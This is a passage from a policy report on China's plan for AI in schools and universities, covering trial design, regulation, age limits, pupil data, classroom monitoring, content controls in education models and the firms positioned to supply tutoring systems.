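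1 + (40 − 1) × 0.15 = 6.85

Multiplying 392 by 6.85 gives about 2,685 pupils, or just over 67 classes. The province therefore needs 68 classes in each group, 136 altogether. The next table gives the number per group under other assumptions, still with classes of 40.

| Smallest effect to detect | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.15 | Correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 116 classes | 269 classes | 422 classes |
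| 0.2 SD | 29 classes | 68 classes | 106 classes |
| 0.3 SD | 13 classes | 30 classes | 47 classes |

Larger classes would hardly reduce the number of classes needed. With 60 pupils in each, the province would still need 65 classes per group. Testing pupils before the trial would reduce the number much more, because researchers could then allow for what pupils already knew. If scores on that test explain half of the variation both within and between classes, 34 classes per group are enough.

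By the same formula, the rural trial of adaptive software, with 105 classes in each group and an average of 27 pupils per class, could have detected an effect as small as about 0.16 SD, even without earlier scores. A trial in one school with two classes could not detect any realistic effect, because it could not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of a better teacher.

Researchers should analyse all pupils in the group they were randomly assigned to, even those who never log in. The Taipei analysis excluded students who dropped out or were suspected of cheating, under criteria set beforehand. Its result therefore applies to students who complete a course honestly, but a ministry needs to know the effect on a whole class. If weak pupils give up on a difficult AI tutor, an analysis of only those who remain will make the tutor look more effective than it is.

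Researchers should publish their plan before a trial starts, naming the main exam, its date and the smallest gain that would justify the cost. Otherwise they can look through ten outcomes and report the best one. Researchers often register their plans late. Loyalka registered the adaptive software trial two weeks after pupils stopped using the software, and Chen registered the Doubao trial three weeks after its sessions ended.

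Evaluations need to follow pupils beyond the end of term. A test at the end of term shows whether pupils learned the material, and another a year later shows whether they kept up. If the losses in the Chinese county are even partly real, the second test could lead to the opposite conclusion from the first.

China has enough schools to supply the 136 classes the province's trial needs. About a quarter of China's 509 base schools for AI education would be enough if each provided one class. But base schools probably have keener teachers and better equipment than most schools, so the ministry should recruit at least half of the classes from ordinary schools and report their results separately.

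## Controlling content, pupil data and age limits

Before a school joins such a trial, somebody has to decide whether its pupils may use the tool. China has no single licence for AI in schools. Internet regulators, education officials and the school each check something different, so a tutoring system that passes one check can still fail another.

### What a system has to pass

In Article 16 of the action plan, the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners call for a deeper security review of education models, so that their output is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good". They also want safety standards for AI applications, clearer norms for smart devices, and procedures for filing, monitoring and emergencies. They warn of fraud, academic misconduct, leaks of private information and exam-oriented "rat races", the exhausting competition known in Chinese as 内卷.

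Article 16 contains no test, threshold or date. For now, suppliers mostly have to follow rules that regulators wrote for the public internet.

| Check | Who carries it out | Basis | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | The company, with the internet regulator | Rules of 2022 and 2023 | Binding on services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Training data, content and complaints | The company | Generative AI rules of 2023 | Binding on services for the public |
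| Ethics review | The developer's own committee, plus outside experts for some high-risk work | Measures of 2026 | Binding where the work carries ethical risks |
| Safety assessment of human-like AI | The company, which reports to the provincial regulator | Rules of July 2026 | Binding on AI that offers emotional company |
| Content review | Whoever manages or uploads the material | Ministry rules of 2022 | Trial rules for education platforms |
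| Security review of education models | Not specified | Article 16 | Ordered, without details |
| Device norms | Not specified | Article 16 | Ordered, without details |
| List of approved tools, then school approval | Education department and school | Ministry guide of 2025 | Guidance |

A general chatbot could clearly sway public opinion, but it is not obvious that a fractions tutor could. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require companies to let users switch off personalised recommendations and to explain the basic logic behind them, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西, 2026). If regulators apply these requirements to learning tools, a parent could ask for the ordinary exercises instead of the recommended ones.

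The ethics measures are recent, and legal commentaries disagree on their dates. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) gives 20 March 2026 as the date of issue, while 段志超, 王雨婷 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, give 2 April for both publication and entry into force. The second article also mentions draft rules on digital humans, which may affect makers of digital presenters for MOOCs.

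A system that a university builds only for its own students may avoid some of these checks. Latham & Watkins says the July rules on human-like AI probably do not cover internal services, because the rules apply to services for the public. If regulators read the other rules in the same way, the local applications that Article 10 encourages would face less outside scrutiny than commercial products, and the school's own approval would matter most.

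That approval rests on the *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025), in which the Chinese Ministry of Education tells education departments to keep a changing "whitelist" of tools and schools to set up a procedure for admitting them. Shanghai's Hongkou district has gone further by issuing its own rules on AI use and setting up an ethics review committee, its education chief, Sun Lei, told the World Digital Education Conference. The conference also produced a national reference point, *人工智能教育伦理：参考框架* (2026), which puts human agency first among its four principles. A committee like Hongkou's still has to turn such principles into questions it can use to assess suppliers.

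A school would learn most of what it needs to know by asking whether the filing covers the product itself or only the underlying model, how the tutor responds to 50 real questions from the school's pupils, where pupils' messages go, and who can switch the tutor off during the school day.

Device rules are the least detailed part of Article 16. A 2021 ministry notice already bars pupils, in principle, from bringing their own phones to school, so classroom AI normally has to run on school equipment. The plan does not specify whether a school tablet's camera may stay on or whether pupils may take the tablet home.

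### What pupils may do at each age

A ministry steering committee wrote the 2025 guide, and it contains no penalties. It sets limits by stage of schooling.

| Stage | What pupils may do with generative AI |
|---|---|
| Primary | No use of open-ended generation on their own; teachers may use it as an aid in class |
| Grades 7–9 | Examine the logic of AI-generated content, to a moderate extent |
| Grades 10–12 | Explore topics with AI while learning the technical principles behind it |

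The guide's ban covers "open-ended" tools that pupils use "on their own", so a grade-four class may write a story with AI on the teacher's screen, but a pupil may not ask a chatbot to write one at home. A program that only chooses among teacher-checked hints is probably not open-ended, although the guide doesn't define the term. This is another reason to start primary schools on the restricted kind of assistant.

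Elsewhere the guide is less consistent. It suggests that younger pupils talk with virtual characters in picture-book software, which sounds fairly open-ended. It also prohibits teachers from "directly using AI to answer students' questions", but Article 7 of the action plan, issued a year later, promotes that kind of automated help. The action plan carries more weight because five central bodies issued it. A school could comply with both documents by letting an AI tutor answer routine questions and having a teacher read the exchanges.

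The limit for primary pupils is hard to enforce outside school. 唐芊尔 and 刘梦泽 (2026), in *如何培养学生做AI的主人*, cite a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces and cities, in which over 60% had used AI. Yu Dongdong, the mother of a Beijing sixth-grader, says in China Daily's *guideline to regulate use of artificial intelligence in schools* that she was "a little" frightened by how polished her son's essays had become with the chatbot Doubao. She now has him write his own essay first and then compare it with an AI version. That seems a better family rule than a ban, and it doesn't require anyone to detect AI-written text.

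### AI that imitates human company

On 10 April 2026, the day the ministry posted the action plan, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies published separate rules on human-like AI, which took effect on 15 July. The rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking in order to provide continuing emotional interaction.

The text, translated in full by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa (2026), exempts learning services only if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction, a condition that summaries often omit. A tutor that marks equations is exempt, but a study companion that remembers a child's bad week and offers comfort every evening may well not be. The listed features of Ningxia's study companion include psychological support, and the 2025 guide suggests that pupils confide in an AI assistant about anxiety, under adult supervision.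 Developers could lose the exemption by adding a friendly personality to increase use.

| | Under 14 | 14 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual relative or partner | Banned | Banned |
| Other emotional AI company | Only with a parent's or guardian's consent | Allowed, in a minors' mode |
| Personal data | Always sensitive; needs a guardian's separate consent | Sensitive only if it concerns something like health |

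In minors' mode, companies must offer time limits and reminders of reality, and let parents see a summary of use and block particular characters. For users of any age, the service must give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. If a user seems likely to commit suicide, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company must assess safety before launch, after a major technical change, and when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers training data, users' ages, emergencies and complaints, but none of the listed items concerns whether the answers are correct.

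The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as a significant expansion of Chinese AI regulation, from controlling content towards addressing wider social harms. Defenders of the final rules stress that the voluntary measures were weak. *严禁向未成年人提供虚拟亲密关系服务* (2026), a commentary on 环球网, notes that many apps did not require identity checks in their youth modes, so teenagers easily got round them.

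In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) also criticise the rules for defining terms imprecisely, leaving the position of the regulated companies unclear and identifying vulnerable people too crudely. They propose taking a user's mental state into account. This makes sense for a lonely 19-year-old, whom the age rules don't protect, but companies would have to collect far more intimate data. Penalties are also low. Where no other law sets one, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, and it applies only if someone's life or health has suffered.

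### Assessing AI literacy without another exam

The ministry released a framework for pupils' AI literacy on 30 November 2026. It has 12 indicators, each with separate descriptions for primary, junior high and senior high school.

| Dimension | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Values | Putting people first; sustainable development |
| Knowledge | Basic principles of AI; AI and society |
| Skills | Defining and dividing a problem; guiding the AI; judging its output; reflecting and improving |
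| Thinking | Computational; systems; critical; innovative |

For primary pupils, the framework stresses that AI can help but "cannot replace" their own thinking, judgement and choices (封面新闻, 2026). Sensibly, only one of the 12 indicators is about giving instructions to an AI system.

Local authorities must include AI literacy in their assessments of education quality and in pupils' comprehensive evaluations, and monitor it regularly. Xinhua's *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026) also quotes a ministry official cautioning against turning the requirements into new exam-oriented criteria. These two instructions are in tension, because comprehensive evaluations already play a part in admission to senior high school in many places, and parents will pay for coaching in anything that affects admission. The simplest way to prevent this would be to assess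 an anonymous sample of pupils, which would show a district how well it teaches AI without giving any child a mark.

The official recommends judging pupils on practical tasks. For example, a teacher could give grade-eight pupils an AI-generated plan for cutting the school's electricity bill that contains two mistakes, and ask them to find the mistakes, question the AI and explain their corrections. A teacher would learn much more from this than from a multiple-choice test about neural networks. But scoring 40 pupils on all 12 indicators takes 480 judgements, or four hours at 30 seconds each, so a teacher could reasonably choose three indicators per task.

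Cai Ke, a professor at Minzu University of China, sees the framework as a way out of the argument over banning AI. He thinks bans push pupils to use it in secret. 唐芊尔 and 刘梦泽 report that he would instead ask how much a pupil used AI, who judges that, and what record of the process remains. Pupils could hand in their first draft and their questions to the AI along with the finished essay.

The ministry says localities lacked clear aims and requirements for each stage, according to Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026). Guangdong had already written two literacy frameworks, one for teachers and one for pupils, and a curriculum guide, according to China Education Daily's *培养适应智能时代发展的中小学生* (2026). The province may now have to reconcile these with the national framework.

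### One pupil's data

Articles 6 and 12 of the action plan require digital records for students and profiles based on their data.

| What the system records | Example | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Name, class, parent's phone number | School and platform |
| Answers | Seven of ten ratio questions wrong | Platform and tutor supplier |
| Habits | Works after 9 p.m.; asks for hints within seconds | Tutor supplier |
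| Messages | "I couldn't do it, my parents were fighting" | Tutor supplier and model supplier |
| Conclusions | Weak at ratios; gives up easily | Whoever keeps the profile |

Xiamen's education bureau expects AI analysis of student data to identify interests, existing knowledge and "cognitive characteristics". Knowing a pupil's interests and existing knowledge helps a tutor choose an exercise, but "cognitive characteristics" is a much vaguer category. For example, a system might label a pupil "gives up easily" when the pupil has only been sleeping badly for a month.

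Because the girl is under 14, the Personal Information Protection Law treats all of her personal information as sensitive and requires a guardian's separate consent to process it, as Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains. The law also requires special rules for handling the data of children this age and an impact assessment beforehand. Public bodies may process data without consent where a legal duty makes it necessary, and a state school might argue that teaching is such a duty, though that argument would be weak for an optional tutor run by a company.

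If each family has a 95% chance of consenting, the chance that all 40 families in a class consent is about 13%. Most classes will therefore have at least one child who can't use the tutor, so the teacher needs an equivalent set of exercises on paper. Without these, parents are consenting so that their child doesn't miss the lesson.

Two years later the girl turns 14, probably in the middle of grade eight, and loses the strictest protection, though her primary school records are still just as personal. A school could easily keep the under-14 standard until the end of grade nine.

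The most familiar danger is a leak. Removing names protects pupils less than one might expect, especially in small schools. Qixi's classes average 12 pupils, so a record that includes school, grade and sex narrows the search to about six children, and one remark about a child's family would be enough to identify the pupil.

A second danger is that officials could use the data for other purposes. Article 8 calls for evaluating the "entire process" of a student's learning, across moral, intellectual, physical, aesthetic and labour education, and Article 10 calls for linking data across departments and platforms. A school could then judge a pupil's character using a note that was originally used to help a tutor pick an easier question. The plan doesn't set a time limit for keeping records, list who may see them, or mention a right to correct a wrong conclusion, though the Personal Information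 Protection Law gives people a general right to correct inaccurate information about themselves.

The company may also want to train its next model on the pupil's messages. The July rules on emotional AI prohibit this for sensitive data without separate consent, and let users copy and delete their chat history. Those rules don't cover an ordinary AI mathematics tutor, so protection for messages sent to one depends on the general data law and on what the buyer writes into the contract.

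The 2025 guide strictly prohibits teachers from entering personal information into AI tools, but it also recommends using AI to analyse pupils' learning data and produce reports that warn of a psychological crisis. The sensible reading is that teachers must keep personal data out of public chatbots and may use it only in school-approved systems. The guide should say so, because a teacher who follows it literally could not use the lesson-preparation agent at Beijing No. 13 Secondary School.

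A cautious school would give the tutor a random number instead of the girl's name and keep the list that matches numbers to names. It would delete her messages after a few weeks and show her parents the profile once a term. The tutor needs a record that she confuses ratios with differences, but this record doesn't have to identify her.

### Analysing behaviour in the classroom

Article 7 requires the use of AI to analyse "classroom teaching behavior" so that teachers can improve. Software can measure how long a teacher talks, how many questions they ask the front row and how long pupils get to think before the teacher gives the answer. Few teachers can estimate these things about their own lessons, and colleagues rarely have time to observe them.

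CSET calls this "surveillance", which goes further than Article 7, since the article mentions teaching behaviour but not pupils' faces. But Article 8 adds automated exam supervision and analysis of "massive multimodal monitoring data" for campus safety. A school that installs cameras for safety and buys software to analyse lessons has the means to watch individual pupils.

The privacy objection to classroom recording is that neither pupils nor teachers can leave the room to avoid it. Recordings may also be kept for years, whereas an inspector's visit ends after 40 minutes. Pupils who know that a camera is being used to monitor them may put their effort into looking attentive. Teachers also have reason to worry, since a head teacher could rank them using a tool meant for self-improvement.

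Nanjing University's "smart classroom system" set off a public dispute of this kind in November 2026. On 4 November the university published a statement addressing claims including that the system affected students' coursework marks, and the national education rumour-refuting platform also responded. *“智慧教室”会侵犯学生隐私？* (新京报, 2026) reports the argument that policy already sets a safe limit but universities must do more to explain themselves. Explanation can correct a false rumour about marks, but it does not address the objection of a student who understands the system and still does not want it to record her.

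Accuracy is also a problem if software judges attention. Suppose that 2 of 40 pupils are not listening, and the software detects 90% of inattentive pupils but wrongly flags 10% of attentive ones. On average it flags 1.8 inattentive pupils and 3.8 attentive ones, so about two-thirds of the flags are wrong. A child who listens while looking out of the window could be repeatedly recorded as inattentive.

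Schools can get most of the benefits officials describe with much less data. A microphone on the teacher's desk is enough to measure talking time and pauses. The software can delete the recording after the lesson and send its summary only to the teacher. A supplier that insists on identifying pupils' faces should have to explain which improvement in teaching requires it.

### How approved values enter education models

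Article 10 requires "value alignment" in the national education models but does not specify the values. They are almost certainly the Party's, since the plan opens by naming Xi Jinping Thought as its guide and Part VI requires the Party's leadership throughout the "entire process" of AI in education.

Political education is also one of the uses of AI. Article 6 orders large models for "ideological and political education" and an immersive form of it that is "available at all times". The planned national corpora also cover it. In November 2026, *让AI赋能真正落在立德树人的育人实践之中* (新华日报, 2026) listed political-education courses among the areas where AI was spreading faster than expected.

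Developers can build values into a tutor at four points. They can choose the texts it learns from, train it with examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, limit it to approved textbooks when it replies, and put a filter between the model and the pupil. The July rules on emotional AI cover the first two. Training data must conform to "socialist core values", and companies should use methods such as negative sampling, which trains the model on examples of what to avoid. The rules also ban content that promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts that deny or belittle the Party's version of history.

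This makes almost no difference in mathematics, but in history and politics it affects what a pupil can find out. A pupil who asks why famine followed the Great Leap Forward might get the textbook's short account, a refusal, or advice to ask a teacher. A question with no agreed answer, such as whether a city should put economic growth before clean air, is easier for a tutor, which can set out both sides without contradicting an official position. Zhang Meiya's lesson on citizens' rights at No. 13 falls between these two cases.

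Defenders of content controls can reasonably point out that every school system decides what to teach, that the Chinese state already compiles the history textbooks, and that an AI tutor that contradicted them would confuse pupils before an exam. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛艳艳, 2026) compares Chinese and American rules on AI companions. It finds that American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and leave most choices to the user, while the Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and asks designers to build values in. The case for the Chinese approach is stronger for a ten-year-old than for a university student.

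The objection is that limits on content are harder to see in a model than in a book. Anyone can read a textbook and notice what is missing, but a pupil can't tell whether an AI tutor lacks information or is barred from giving it. In its new framework, the ministry asks pupils to think critically about AI output. They will get plenty of practice with wrong sums and invented sources, but very little with political claims if the tutor gives only one account. The student profile makes this worse because the system may record who asks awkward questions, and pupils who suspect this will probably stop asking them.

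Filters also block harmless questions. If pupils ask 22 million questions a day and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of them, 220,000 go unanswered daily, many of them probably about history, law or health. Companies have a strong incentive to block too much, since regulators punish them for forbidden answers but needless refusals carry no penalty. Reviewers could partly correct this by running several years of ordinary exam questions through the tutor and publishing how many it refuses.

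When a topic is off limits, the tutor should tell the pupil so and suggest asking a teacher, without adding the question to the pupil's profile. The state would still control the content, but the pupil would know that the answer was incomplete.

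## The platforms and companies placed to supply the systems

The action plan does not name a company to build the tutors, textbooks or courses. The only agent that the Chinese Ministry of Education and its partners name is Kejiaohui, a research-matching agent that does not teach. A supplier that advertises itself as the plan's chosen partner is therefore exaggerating.

Article 13 of the plan encourages companies to join in research and invites long-term state and private capital into educational technology. Article 14 encourages companies to help write standards for AI applications, model evaluation and data security. They know the technology well, but a supplier could end up helping to write the standards used to evaluate its own model.

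Four tests help to show how well placed a firm is:

- whether it holds rights to approved textbooks or to university courses;
- how many schools or universities already use its products;
- whether it has its own education model or can license one;
- whether officials have selected it for a national list or put its work on the national platform.

These four tests measure a firm's position, not the quality of its products, so a firm could pass them all and still sell a tutoring system that doesn't help pupils learn.

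### Publishers

People's Education Press publishes the state-compiled school textbooks in morality and law, Chinese, and history. A developer who wants a history tutor to quote the textbook can ask only this publisher for permission. In mathematics or English, the developer can choose among several approved editions, so the press has less power over the terms.

Higher Education Press is the closest equivalent for universities and vocational colleges, but it faces more competition because lecturers can choose other books. It belongs to the same state-owned group as People's Education Press. It has digital textbooks, its own authoring system and a stake in online courses through iCourse. It is also interested in vocational training. At the World Digital Education Conference in May, its deputy chief editor, Zhang Ze, described "future training centres" where students could make mistakes more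 safely, according to the conference papers.

The provincial publishing groups, such as Phoenix in Jiangsu, Central South in Hunan and Southern in Guangdong, publish their own approved textbooks and also print and distribute People's Education Press books under licence. They know the local schools and already deliver to them every term. But a licence to print a textbook does not automatically allow a group to load the text into an AI assistant, so the groups may have to negotiate again for the People's Education Press books they already sell.

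Publishers also face competition over exercises. A policy called 一教一辅 broadly means one recommended workbook for each textbook. In its annual report for 2025, the AI company iFlytek, 科大讯飞 (2026), describes the tighter limits on workbooks as an opening for its digital homework. It reports that over 2,000 schools use homework books adapted to their own school, and that it is working on district versions in more than 100 areas. If these replace printed workbooks, publishers will lose income just when they need to invest in digital textbooks. Shanghai's rules could slow the change, because exercises that form part of a textbook's content need approval there.

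### The four MOOC platforms

The main MOOC platforms are the obvious suppliers of smart MOOCs, because they already hold thousands of courses and have relationships with the universities that made them. The Open University of China's digest *数字化学习资源建设动态追踪 第5期* compares four of these platforms. All four are moving from hosting courses or licensing material towards selling AI tools.

**XuetangX** grew out of Tsinghua University and sells teaching software to other universities. Its course system has three layers: a language model, a search engine and the applications that students see. The company also runs Rain Classroom, which connects a lecturer's slides with students' phones. Version 7.0, released in March 2026, combines an AI teaching assistant, a study companion, help during the lecture and automatic marking.

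XuetangX has more than 2,700 AI-supported courses. If each had needed the 182 hours of checking estimated earlier for a full conversion, experts would have spent about 491,000 hours on them, or roughly 280 years of full-time work. Many have probably had a lighter upgrade, such as an AI tutor or better search. A university should ask XuetangX which courses have new lessons rather than just an added chat window.

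Because Tsinghua's OpenMAIC is open source, a rival can build on some of the same university's research without buying from XuetangX.

**iCourse**, known in Chinese as 中国大学MOOC, is effectively a joint venture between Higher Education Press and the internet company NetEase. It uses data from its courses to recommend material and plan learning paths. It also offers lecturers tools that draft lesson plans, assemble tests and analyse students' progress. The digest describes it as an important part of the national platform for higher education. This gives iCourse access to universities that a newcomer would need years to gain, although its AI features sound similar to those of other platforms.

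**Chaoxing** started with digital books and other library material. It now has its own education model, Huiya (汇雅), and in February 2025 it began building a medical education model with Peking University's Health Science Center. It is also working on more than 2,000 public knowledge bases and sells a classroom terminal called the "super blackboard". Chaoxing may be convenient for a college that wants library material, course software and classroom equipment from one supplier.

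The digest describes Chaoxing's library as a barrier that technology companies cannot quickly overcome. This is plausible, but owning a copy of a book is different from having the right to train a model on it. Chaoxing's advantage therefore depends partly on its contracts with authors and publishers, which may long predate AI tutors.

**Zhihuishu** began by sharing courses between universities. It now sells knowledge graphs and agents as separate products, so a department can buy a graph for one course without replacing its teaching platform. Zhihuishu has developed its own model, Damingbai (大明白), and builds specialised models with Zhejiang University, Tianjin University and Harbin Engineering University. One of its showcase smart MOOCs is Zhejiang University's introduction to AI. Zhihuishu's dialogue algorithm passed the national filing procedure in 2024, but passing does not mean its answers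 are correct.

Zhihuishu's operator, Shanghai Able Digital Science & Tech, listed in Hong Kong in December 2025 and publishes full accounts, so a university can check its finances before signing a long contract.

Course platforms outside China have started to merge. The American companies Coursera and Udemy, which merged in May 2026, had combined revenue of over $1.5 billion in 2025. The digest concludes from this and other mergers that it is becoming harder to grow just by attracting people to courses. If that is also true in China, the platforms there may be selling AI tools because they need another way to grow.

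Universities can also supply these systems. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications has built an app store for teaching, research and campus life. According to the conference papers, some of its applications have spread to more than 1,100 institutions in China and abroad. That reach makes the university a serious competitor to companies whose main product is a marking assistant or a course chatbot.

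### iFlytek's position in schools

iFlytek sells almost everything a school might use for human-machine teaching, including classroom screens, marking machines, lesson-preparation software and tablets. Its 科大讯飞 annual report is unusually detailed, but the figures below are the company's own.

| What iFlytek reports for 2025 | Figure | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers served by its Spark assistant | Over 800,000 | How many use it every week |
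| Schools with its marking machines | Over 3,000 | How many classes and subjects use them |
| Pieces of homework marked a day | Over 3.6 million | How many marks are wrong |
| Share of the market for marking machines | Over 75% | Which products count as competitors |
| Renewals of marking services | Over 80% | Whether this counts schools or money |
| Cities, districts and counties with its teaching systems | Over 100 | How many of their schools take part |

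The marking figures are at least consistent with each other, since they work out at about 1,200 pieces of homework a day per school, which is plausible for a large school. But 3,000 schools are only about 1.3% of the 228,000 connected to the national platform, so iFlytek has a 75% share of a market that most schools have not entered.

The renewal rate is more useful than the number of teachers, because a school that pays a second time has at least seen the machine in use. However, it may also renew because it has already bought the equipment. iFlytek also claims that its regional systems cut teachers' marking burden by over 90% and raise pupils' mastery of earlier mistakes by more than 20%, but it does not describe a comparison group for either result.

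iFlytek's examination work gives it another advantage. The company reports that more than 40 examination projects use its scoring technology, and says it has nearly the whole market for automated English listening and speaking tests in senior high school entrance examinations. That experience should help it mark homework. It could also lead parents to think that an iFlytek tablet is built around what examiners want, so examination authorities should keep the scoring work well separated from the company's sales to families.

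iFlytek describes its Spark model as the only mainstream general model in China trained entirely on domestic computing power. The company uses its own definition of "mainstream", which covers the ten models with the most app downloads or the largest shares of tenders. The claim still matters, because Article 16 requires AI applications to be secure, trustworthy and controllable. If officials take this to mean Chinese chips as well as Chinese software, iFlytek will have an easier time than some competitors.

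However, it does not make everything itself. Its list of research projects includes one to develop marking and tutoring for its home learning tablets, partly to end their dependence on Xiaoyuan, a brand of the education company Yuanfudao. A school that buys a complete system may therefore also depend on a supplier it does not know about.

### Can iFlytek afford to keep going?

Schools need a supplier that will still be correcting faults and updating its models in five years. iFlytek's revenue rose 16.1% to 27.1 billion yuan in 2025, according to the broker's note *科大讯飞 (002230)* (2026). Its education revenue grew 24% to about 9 billion yuan, or 33.1% of the total. The education figure includes learning tablets that families buy, so it does not measure sales to schools alone.

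iFlytek's 2026 results are less reassuring. 每日经济新闻's *科大讯飞：前三季度净利润同比增长132.83%* (2026) gives revenue of 18.2 billion yuan for the first nine months, 7% more than a year earlier. The 133% rise in profit in the headline is a change from a loss of about 67 million yuan to a profit of 22 million, or roughly 0.1% of revenue. iFlytek's half-year summary shows a loss of 204 million yuan by the end of June, so the third quarter was only just profitable enough to offset it.

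吕 (2026), in *科大讯飞Q3营收增长接近8%，高研发投入下扣非仍亏损*, reports that without items outside its ordinary business, the company would have lost 763 million yuan instead of making this small profit. Those items included 471 million yuan in government subsidies and a gain of 370 million yuan on financial assets, mainly because firms it had invested in went public. Customers also owed the company 17.8 billion yuan, almost as much as its revenue for the nine months.

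iFlytek is unlikely to disappear soon, though. It raised 4 billion yuan from new shares in April, with a national AI investment fund among the buyers, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is its largest shareholder. About 800 million yuan of the new money is for its education model and related products, according to the company's April notice to investors. What schools should worry about more is whether the company will put its effort into them.

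Its stated strategy is to strengthen consumer sales, deepen sales to businesses and be selective about government work. Its development spending points the same way. In 2025 iFlytek recorded the following amounts as assets, which leaves out research that it charged directly against profit:

- about 339 million yuan for home learning tablets and their content;
- about 73 million yuan for school marking, homework and exam analysis;
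- about 49 million yuan for a shared education model platform;
- about 16 million yuan for its university course platform.

Some of the work on tablets will also help schools, since a good explanation of fractions is useful at home and in class. But the company spent nearly five times as much on products for the home as on the three school products. Still, 吕 reports that education revenue grew by over 20% in the third quarter of 2026, while the company was cutting back its "smart city" work for local governments. For now, the company seems to want to keep schools among its public customers.

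iFlytek's university platform was still in development at the end of 2025. It would combine a knowledge graph, an AI assistant and help with building courses, which would bring the company into direct competition with XuetangX and Zhihuishu.

### Other companies in the classroom

Seewo, a brand of the Guangzhou electronics company CVTE, is best known for the large interactive screens in Chinese classrooms. It has added AI tools for preparing lessons and analysing lesson recordings. The analysis tool closely fits Article 7, and Seewo can easily introduce it to schools that already use its screens. Before accepting a free trial, a head teacher may want to ask where the recordings are sent.

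NetDragon, a Hong Kong-listed company, makes computer games and education products. It controls the business behind Promethean classroom screens, which sell mainly outside China. Its strongest qualification as a supplier within China is its technical work on the national platform. If the ministry has NetDragon build more of the platform, the company could benefit from the action plan without selling to individual schools.

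TAL was one of China's largest tutoring companies until the government restricted for-profit tutoring in school subjects in 2021. It has since moved further into learning tablets and teaching content. Its trial with Beijing Normal University in more than 60 Beijing schools gives it a partner that trains teachers, which many rivals lack. But TAL has mostly served families who choose and pay for extra lessons, while schools must also teach children who would never have signed up for them.

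Huawei is better placed to supply computing and university laboratories than digital textbooks. Its AI Practice Labs are for university students who combine AI with another subject. Huawei and Beijing Institute of Technology opened one in March 2026 for robotics-related AI, law and chemistry, Xinhua reported. At the May conference, Du Min, head of Huawei's higher education business, spoke of turning the company's work in different industries into courses and practical projects. This work is more relevant to training AI specialists under Articles 2 and 3 than to the three items in Article 12.

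### General models

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek make general language models that education companies can adapt. These five developers can earn money from textbooks without understanding the textbook approval system, because a publisher can supply the text and a platform can build the tutor while one of the five provides the model.

The companies differ in how they reach schools. Alibaba and Tencent own workplace messaging services that many schools use to contact parents. Pupils already use ByteDance's Doubao for homework without waiting for their school to adopt it. Baidu offers its models through its cloud business. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and many of Alibaba's Qwen models, so a university can run a tutor on its own computers and keep students' messages there.

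iResearch's *2026年中国GenAI+教育行业发展报告* (2026) credits DeepSeek and other Chinese models with making real-time, personal teaching software practical, through more efficient models and open release. This has helped small suppliers most. They no longer need to train a large model before they can sell a tutor, but neither do their competitors.

Model makers can also change their prices suddenly. In May 2024 Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97%, and Baidu made two models free the same day. For text tutoring, however, the model's price may matter less than one would expect.

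The earlier estimate has a tenth of China's school pupils asking one question a day, with the model either answering briefly or reasoning at length first. This example also assumes that a model maker charges 3 yuan per million output tokens and that the school year has 200 days.

| Length of output | Tokens a day | Cost a day | Cost a school year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 6.6 billion | 19,800 yuan | About 4 million yuan |
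| 3,000 tokens | 66 billion | 198,000 yuan | About 40 million yuan |

Even the higher figure is less than half a percent of iFlytek's 2025 education revenue. The estimate excludes input text, speech and images, and a tutor that reads a long textbook passage before every answer could cost several times more. Still, halving the model's price would save the country perhaps 20 million yuan a year. Checking content, training teachers and supporting schools will probably cost far more than generating the model's text.

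### The firms against the four tests

"None shown" in the table does not mean that a firm has none. For example, some of these companies may have developed models in the ministry's 2025 selection.

| Supplier | Approved or licensed content | Schools or universities served | Model | Official selection or national platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Education Press | State-compiled textbooks and its own editions | Schools nationwide, through textbooks | Could license one | Publishes the state-compiled set |
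| Higher Education Press | University and vocational textbooks | Universities and colleges | Could license one | Through iCourse |
| Provincial publishing groups | Their own approved textbooks, others under licence | Mainly schools in their province | Could license one | Approved textbooks |
| XuetangX | University courses | Universities; over 2,700 AI-supported courses | Uses one; maker unclear | None shown |
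| iCourse | University courses | Universities | Uses AI tools; maker unclear | Part of the national higher-education platform |
| Chaoxing | Digital books and courses | Universities | Own, Huiya | None shown |
| Zhihuishu | Shared university courses | Universities | Own, Damingbai | Algorithm filing only |
| iFlytek | Its own exercises and lessons | Over 3,000 schools for marking (company figure) | Own, Spark | Work in 13 of 20 national demonstration areas (company figure) |
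| Seewo | None shown | Schools, through classroom screens | Own | None shown |
| NetDragon | None shown | Screens mainly abroad | None shown | Technical work on the platform (company claim) |
| TAL | Its own teaching content | Over 60 Beijing schools in a trial | Own | Beijing's city marketplace |
| Huawei | None shown | Universities, through laboratories | Own | None shown |
| Alibaba and Tencent | None shown | Schools, through messaging services | Own | None shown |
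| ByteDance | None shown | Pupils at home | Own, Doubao | None shown |
| Baidu and DeepSeek | None shown | Through other developers | Own | None shown |

No firm clearly passes all four. iFlytek comes close, but it lacks the approved textbooks, and its work in demonstration areas is different from having a product on a national list. People's Education Press has the strongest rights but would need a partner for much of the technology.

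### Where the advantage may lie

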